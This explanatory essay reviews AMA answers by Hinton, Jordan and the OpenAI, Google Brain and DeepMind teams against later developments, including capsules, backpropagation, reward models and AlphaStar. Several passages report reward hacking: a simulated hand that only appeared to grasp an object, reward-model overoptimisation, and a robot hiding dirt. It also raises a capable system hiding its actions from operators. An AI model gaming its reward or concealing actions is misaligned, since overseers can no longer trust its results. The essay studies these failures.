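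Hinton was also impressed by DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine, an RNN with a separate memory that had learned to sort lists. He wrote that it was the first time he had believed deep learning would do "real reasoning in the not too distant future". Even LeCun now grants that AI can prove mathematical theorems, as Jo reported. But the models reason by writing out long chains of steps, which fits poorly with another of Hinton's answers. He had observed that the brain recognises objects and understands sentences in few successive steps, and thought artificial networks should do the same. Instead, artificial networks came to use more steps, and the one that won the ImageNet competition in 2015 had 152 layers.

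In one answer, Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster". In a convolutional network, max-pooling divides the map of detected features into small regions and keeps only the strongest signal in each. If four neighbouring detectors give 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the next layer receives 0.9. This reduces computation and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in the image, but it discards the exact position of each feature. A network that detects two eyes and a mouth, but not how they are arranged, might classify a jumbled face as a normal one.

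Hinton wanted to replace pooling with capsules, small groups of neurons that he compared to columns in the brain's cortex. KDnuggets could report only the outline of the idea. Three years later, *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), by Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, presented a working version.

1. Each capsule in a lower layer stands for a part, such as a nose, and outputs a vector u. The length of u gives the probability that the part is present, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and tilt.
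2. The network multiplies u by a learned matrix W to get a prediction Wu for each larger object that the part might belong to. A nose at a certain angle implies a face at a certain angle.
3. Each lower capsule divides its output among the possible objects, evenly at first.
4. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions that reach it and scales the sum to a length below one, which gives its own vector v.
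5. The network compares each prediction with v. Where the two agree, the lower capsule sends more of its output there, and steps 3 to 5 repeat, usually three times.

The face capsule responds strongly when the nose and the mouth imply the same face, because their predictions reinforce each other. The response stays weak if the predictions conflict, as they do when the mouth is above the eyes.

The method worked very well on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.25%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks voting together had an error rate of 10.6%, compared with about 3% for the best conventional networks. Hinton had suggested in his AMA that capsules might be harder to fool with slightly altered images, and a 2018 version did resist some such attacks better than conventional networks. But the repeated routing was slow and poorly suited to hardware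 and software built for ordinary layers. Hinton redesigned capsules several times and in 2021 published a successor, GLOM, as an idea without a working system.

Pooling has since become less common. A month after Hinton's AMA, Springenberg and colleagues in Freiburg showed that a convolutional network could drop pooling without losing accuracy by moving its pattern detectors across the image in larger steps. Since 2020 many vision systems have been transformers, which cut the image into patches and label each with its position. Hinton was therefore right that networks could do without pooling, but its success was hardly a disaster, since it didn't hold researchers back for long.

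He also predicted that the long-term future of machine learning was probably something that reviewers for NIPS, the field's main conference, would "certainly reject". The 2017 conference accepted papers on both his capsules and the transformer. These acceptances count against his prediction so far, but it was about the long term and could still prove right.

### Jordan and Hinton on the brain, hype and big data

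The brain inspired the design of capsules, and Jordan had doubted on two occasions that neuroscience could guide engineers in this way. In his September 2014 AMA, he wrote mainly about what businesses need. Gradient Flow's *Bits from the Data Store* quotes him calling neural networks "one important tool in the toolbox", but one he rarely used as a consultant. His clients wanted answers within a time limit, error bars on their database queries, warnings when a system had broken, and experiments that could show cause and effect.

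Jordan made sharper remarks in his IEEE Spectrum interview of 3 October. He told Gomes that deep learning was largely a rebranding of neural networks from the 1980s, and that it was "patently false" to think it relied on an understanding of the brain. Artificial neurons do not fire in spikes, and he thought it "pretty clear" that the brain does not use backpropagation.

The magazine made Jordan's views sound harsher than they were. It wrote in its introduction that he dismissed brain-inspired chips as probably a fool's errand. In the reply that Lev-Ari reposted, Jordan wrote that this was neither his phrase nor his thought, and that such chips were reasonable and even exciting to explore, although he would have started with the algorithms. He also disowned the phrase "big-data boondoggles" and complained that the interviewer kept pressing him for black-and-white answers to grey questions.

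Hinton's answer on the forum in November was more cautious than the dispute suggests. He agreed that researchers were a long way from understanding how the brain learns, and saw only "a small chance" that the cortex uses backpropagation. He defended the ideas that deep learning owes a debt to brain research and that the brain learns many layers of features by small adjustments.

The evidence favours Jordan on backpropagation. The method sends error signals backwards through the same connections that carried the signals forward, and neuroscientists have not found the cortex doing this. In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn even when the backward connections are random, which removed one objection, but such schemes did much worse on large image collections. Hinton himself wrote in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) that backpropagation remained implausible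 as a model of the cortex. Hinton has some support on the layers of features. Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that networks trained only to recognise objects predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. But the resemblance has helped neuroscientists more than engineers. The transformer's design draws little on anatomy, and AI companies train their models on graphics processors rather than brain-like chips.

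Jordan's views on language and hype have held up less well. In the interview he said he would spend a billion dollars on language, and gave "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" as a question Google could not handle. He expected progress to start in a narrow field such as geography and widen slowly. Language models instead learned from text on every subject at once, and today's chatbots understand the question, including the word "not". He has nonetheless continued to criticise the hype. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) recalls his 2018 essay arguing that the AI revolution had not happened yet and that the field should become a human-centred branch of engineering. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026) introduced him as someone who had never thought of himself as an AI researcher.

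His only forecast with a time frame, also from the interview, was of a "big-data winter". He said that within two to five years people would decide that big data had come and gone, and money for data analysis would be hard to find. By October 2019, when the five years ended, the phrase "big data" had gone out of fashion, but companies were spending more on data than in 2014.

Jordan's reasoning was sounder than his forecast. The number of combinations of facts about a person grows exponentially with the number of facts, so a large database allows far more hypotheses than its data can properly test. If an analyst tests a million false hypotheses and accepts a one-in-twenty risk of error on each, about 50,000 will pass by chance. Jordan worried most about medicine. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program from the hospital software company Epic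 that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and still raised alarms for 18% of all patients. Jordan had asked for error bars around every prediction. Chatbots still do not reliably provide them, and their false answers often look as confident as their true ones.

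## What the OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind teams said

The professors mostly offered opinions and forecasts. OpenAI's team also made promises about its own conduct, some of which it has not kept. Google Brain's session is best remembered for one dismissive remark about the dangers of AI. DeepMind's two sessions were about programs that had beaten expert players at games, and about a dispute over whether one program had won fairly.

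### OpenAI on control and openness

In January 2016, a user asked whether OpenAI would have an ethics committee or rely on its researchers' judgement. In answers that Futurism reprinted, Ilya Sutskever said OpenAI would build a committee "seriously over time", starting with Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He also wrote that it would be important at some point to solve the control problem, which is how to keep a very capable AI doing what people want. His example was a capable robot "whose reward function itself is a large neural network", because it might be hard to predict what such a robot would want.

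In a board game, the reward is a line of code, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody can write a line like that for tidying a kitchen well, so engineers train a second network to imitate people's judgements and use its scores as the reward. Those scores are reliable only in situations that resemble the network's training examples. Reinforcement learning then pushes the robot towards whatever scores highest, including situations where the scores are wrong. Engineers can't find those errors in advance by reading the code, because the goal is spread over millions of weights.

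Sutskever said nobody could build such a system yet. Seventeen months later, in June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had a simulated version running. They trained a reward network on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and about 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. In another task, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

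OpenAI later used the same method to train ChatGPT. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman (one of the guests in 2016) and Jacob Hilton measured how it fails. They had a language model write many answers, kept the one that the reward network scored highest, and checked its quality with a larger network that stood in for human judges. The improvement in quality, R, followed R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection had moved the model from its original behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls even as the reward network's scores keep rising. Like LeCun, Sutskever thought the danger was still some way off, but he named a mechanism that turned out to be real.

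Another user asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. Greg Brockman replied that the mission of benefiting humanity was fixed, but everything else was a tactic, and that openness was the best tactic for now. He said OpenAI would be transparent about any change of approach unless transparency seemed unsafe, and would "prioritize safety given an irreconcilable conflict". Wojciech Zaremba added that most of the research would use public datasets, and that if OpenAI came to rely on a company's private data, it would press for an anonymised release or would use less of that data.

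About a week before the session, Sutskever had been blunter in an email to Musk, Altman and Brockman, which OpenAI published in 2024 during its dispute with Musk. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy for recruitment. Brockman's answer on the forum was honest about the principle, but the team did not mention recruitment as a motive.

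In February 2019 OpenAI did what Brockman had promised and restricted a release on safety grounds for the first time. It held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition as well as safety. Sutskever told the Verge that month that the early openness had been a mistake. OpenAI had also abandoned Zaremba's policy on data. In August 2025 it released two models that anyone could download, after testing whether misusers could retrain them for hacking or biological weapons, but it did not make its strongest models downloadable.

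The user had asked about only two things that might conflict, and money turned out to be a third. Brockman had little reason to raise it, because OpenAI was then a non-profit that described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm that capped early investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation with no such cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

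The ethics committee left little trace. Musk quit the board in 2018. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, then dissolved the team in May 2024 when both men left. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A smaller mission alignment team lasted until February 2026. The board still has a safety committee, which Altman left in September 2024. It can stop the release of a model, which is more power than the 2016 plan mentioned, but neither a veto over releases nor a rule for finished products would have covered the escapes of July 2026.

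### Karpathy's missing ingredients

One user asked whether AGI would follow within weeks if a genie upgraded a Titan X graphics card to its equivalent from 2050, 2100 or 3000. Andrej Karpathy thought it would not. He wrote that computing power, data and algorithms all limited progress, and that the data had to be "in a very specific processed form", not just available on the internet. A card from 2100 would train his existing networks faster, he said, but he would still lack richer data and environments. Even with thousands of robots collecting data, researchers would not know "what objective to optimize".

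Extra computing power was worth more than Karpathy thought, because the objective and much of the data were already available. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million web pages, selected by following links from Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit's voters did much of the filtering. For GPT-3 the company filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes. Karpathy had described the objective in a popular blog post in May 2015, about networks that learned to imitate Shakespeare by predicting the next character, and Brockman praised the post in the same AMA. Nobody knew how capable networks trained this way could become, partly because nobody could afford the computing needed to find out. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a single Titan X some 1,500 years.

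But he was right about the later stages. A network trained only on web text learns to continue text and does not reliably follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, many of them written by hired workers, and then on rankings of its outputs. People preferred answers from a fine-tuned version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. Laboratories now also build training environments, such as copies of websites or software projects with automatic tests, where an agent attempts a task and a program checks the result. These are very close to what Karpathy said he was missing. In August 2025 he said that internet text mattered most at first, then example conversations, and now environments. He added that he was "bearish" on reinforcement learning as the way to use them.

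In October 2025 Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away because agents could not yet learn continually from their work. His view of programming soon changed, and in February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had started to work in December. In March he let one experiment on his small language model for two days, and it found about 20 improvements that together cut training time by 11%. These improvements were tuning rather than invention, but in 2016 he had listed "algorithms" among the things that people still had to supply.

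### Google Brain on the apocalypse and on diversity

The press reported Jeff Dean's August 2016 answer in two versions. In *The Head of Google's Brain Team*, an article for the news site Recode, Bhuiyan (2016) quoted him as calling an AI apocalypse "a completely made-up fear" and said he was worried about the lack of diversity in AI research. Only the ACS report included his concern about safety and policy, so anyone who read only Recode would have concluded that he dismissed the whole subject.

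Some of his colleagues were already working on it. Seven weeks earlier, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, had announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It discusses five problems, which Olah illustrated mostly with a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
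- **Reward hacking:** it covers a mess with something it cannot see through, instead of cleaning it up.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn from people's feedback without asking for it too often.
- **Safe exploration:** it may try out new ways of mopping, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits learned on a factory floor may be unsafe in an office.

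Olah said these issues were minor at the time but would matter for future systems. Dean's position is broadly consistent with this, since someone can worry about accidents and still consider the end of the world a fantasy. But nothing in the list limits how bad the accidents can get. A robot that hides dirt from its own camera is a nuisance, but a far more capable system could have the same fault and hide its actions from its operators. Dario Amodei, the paper's lead author, and Olah later helped found Anthropic. In 2023 Amodei signed the same statement on extinction as Bengio and Hinton.

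In Patel's interview *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* (2025), Dean placed himself between two extremes, the view that AI will overwhelm people and the view that there is nothing to worry about, and argued for steering how society uses the technology. In March 2026 he and other Google and OpenAI employees signed a court brief backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He had also become bolder about capabilities. In Sequoia Capital's *Google’s Jeff Dean on the Coming Era of Virtual Engineers* (2025), he predicted that AI would work at the level of a junior engineer within a year, which happened months early if Karpathy's account of coding agents is right.

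In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who led a team on AI ethics in Dean's division, left Google after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Dean said the company had accepted her resignation. Dean had told the forum he cared about diversity and about AI safety and policy. The dispute involved both, since Gebru was one of the field's best-known black researchers and her paper dealt with safety and policy. Dean later apologised for how the company had handled the dispute.

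The team's technical answers drew less attention. Dean told the forum that one of the team's "moonshots" was an algorithm that could understand, summarise and answer questions about hundreds of documents. By February 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could process roughly 700,000 words at once. His colleague Greg Corrado complained that learning algorithms were "wildly ‘inefficient’ data consumers" compared with people. They still are: DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained on about 1.4 trillion words and word fragments, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13.

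### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar learned

The AlphaGo that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had begun by studying human games. AlphaGo Zero, the subject of DeepMind's October 2017 paper, began with random moves. Its network looked at a position and produced two things: a probability p for each possible move, and an estimate v, between −1 and 1, of who would win. Before every move the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations. This search gave a new set of probabilities, π, which was usually better than p because the program had looked ahead. When the game ended, the result z was 1 or −1. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

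(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the forecast of the winner, and the second teaches the network to guess at once what the search took much longer to find. A better network makes the next search better, so the program always has a teacher slightly stronger than itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

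Go suits this method because both players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough to simulate exactly, and even a random game produces a winner to learn from. StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, has none of these advantages. Players cannot see most of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind counted up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a program has to take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won.

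AlphaStar therefore learned first from human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, uses aircraft to show why this was needed. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and flies them badly, so trial and error steers it away from a strategy that might have won with practice. The team trained AlphaStar to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, which put it above 84% of ranked players. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, was surprised that imitation worked so well in a game with thousands of decisions. AlphaStar then improved by playing, with a penalty for straying too far from human habits. The developers told the forum, in an answer quoted by the Alignment Newsletter, that this made it "much easier to discover unlikely strategies"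 than pure self-play. In a shortened test, a version without any human data scored 149, compared with 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent and 1,540 for the full method.

Self-play had another weakness in StarCraft, where strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that plays only its latest version can cycle through the same strategies forever. DeepMind instead kept a "league" of past and present versions to play against. A main agent A met an old opponent B with a probability proportional to (1 − P)^k, where P is A's chance of beating B and k sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With k = 2, A would be 25 times as likely to play an opponent it beat 50% of the time as one it beat 90% of the time. Other agents were trained only to find the main agents' flaws.

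### Did AlphaStar win by strategy or by speed?

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Of the game's three races, MaNa played his usual one, but TLO did not. When DeepMind revealed the results on 24 January 2019, MaNa played another version live. The earlier versions could see all visible parts of the map at once, but this one had to move a camera as people do, and it had trained for only seven days. MaNa won by harassing its base until it mismanaged its army.

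DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. It had averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Critics replied that the averages were irrelevant. A widely shared analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, summarised by Boing Boing, argued that people pad their totals with pointless "spam" clicks, while AlphaStar could make every action useful at critical moments. On 29 January DeepMind added a note to its post saying that TLO's rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

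The developers also defended themselves in the AMA, saying they had consulted TLO and the game's maker, Blizzard, and had capped AlphaStar at 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, 400 over fifteen, 320 over thirty and 300 over a full minute. But the five-second cap still allows 50 precise actions in that time. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked the recordings. MaNa's fastest burst in their second game, at 615 actions a minute, came early on from switching between groups of units for no obvious purpose, while AlphaStar's came in battle. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of a person exceeding 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat, while AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every win over MaNa. The gap is large, though the exact numbers are uncertain because Korzekwa, who admitted he was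 no expert, judged by eye which actions belonged to combat.

AlphaStar also needed decent strategy to get into battles where its speed could decide the game. Hobbyists had written StarCraft II bots that made 70,000 actions a minute and still lost to opponents with better judgement.

DeepMind changed the conditions for its second test, published in October 2019. AlphaStar now had to use the camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, each of which the game might count as up to three. It played all three races anonymously on Blizzard's European server. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported 61 wins in 90 games against high-ranking players. Its ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. TLO, who had advised on the limits, said AlphaStar no longer felt superhuman, and MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses.

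These results suggest that AlphaStar's strategy was good enough for the top fraction of a percent of players, and that speed contributed to its clean sweep of MaNa. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepMind had also retrained the program from scratch and it faced different opponents. AlphaStar never beat the world's best player, although Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, credits it with beating the world's best.

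### From games to general intelligence

David Silver told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *We spoke to Google about their AI*, that DeepMind really wanted to know whether machines could acquire people's "general learning capabilities", and that games were a place to start. The programs showed that one family of methods could cope with hidden information and long delays before a reward. But each AlphaStar agent knew only one game, after up to 200 years of play, and the team did not test whether people could learn to exploit it over repeated matches. In Go, researchers in 2022 trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a superhuman program that had learned by self-play, and it found one. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned to exploit the flaw himself and won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

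Of the two approaches, AlphaStar's is closer to the training of today's language models, which also learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Oriol Vinyals still saw room to improve both stages when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, writing that there were "no walls in sight" for the first and that the second was "a total greenfield".

In remarks quoted by Kahn, Silver said that language models were powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and that AI systems would have to "figure things out for themselves". Kahn illustrates the argument with a move AlphaGo made against Lee that commentators took for a mistake but that helped it win. If human raters had been scoring the moves, they might have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning,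 and Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that three of Silver's AlphaStar colleagues have joined him.

AlphaStar itself fits this plan poorly, since it made almost no progress without human games. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system that Silver worked on, also fits it poorly, because it combined reinforcement learning with a pre-trained language model to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Models that began with human text have since proved theorems that no person had proved. This supports Silver's view that reinforcement learning is valuable, but not his view that systems need to discard what people know.

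Outside games and mathematics, someone or something also has to score the agent's results. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, proposed rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep if the goal is fitness. A neural network would combine the measurements into a single reward, and the user's feedback would correct it over time. This resembles the robot Sutskever described in 2016. The proposal depends on people noticing a bad reward before the agent has acted on it much, which is harder when the agent knows more than they do.
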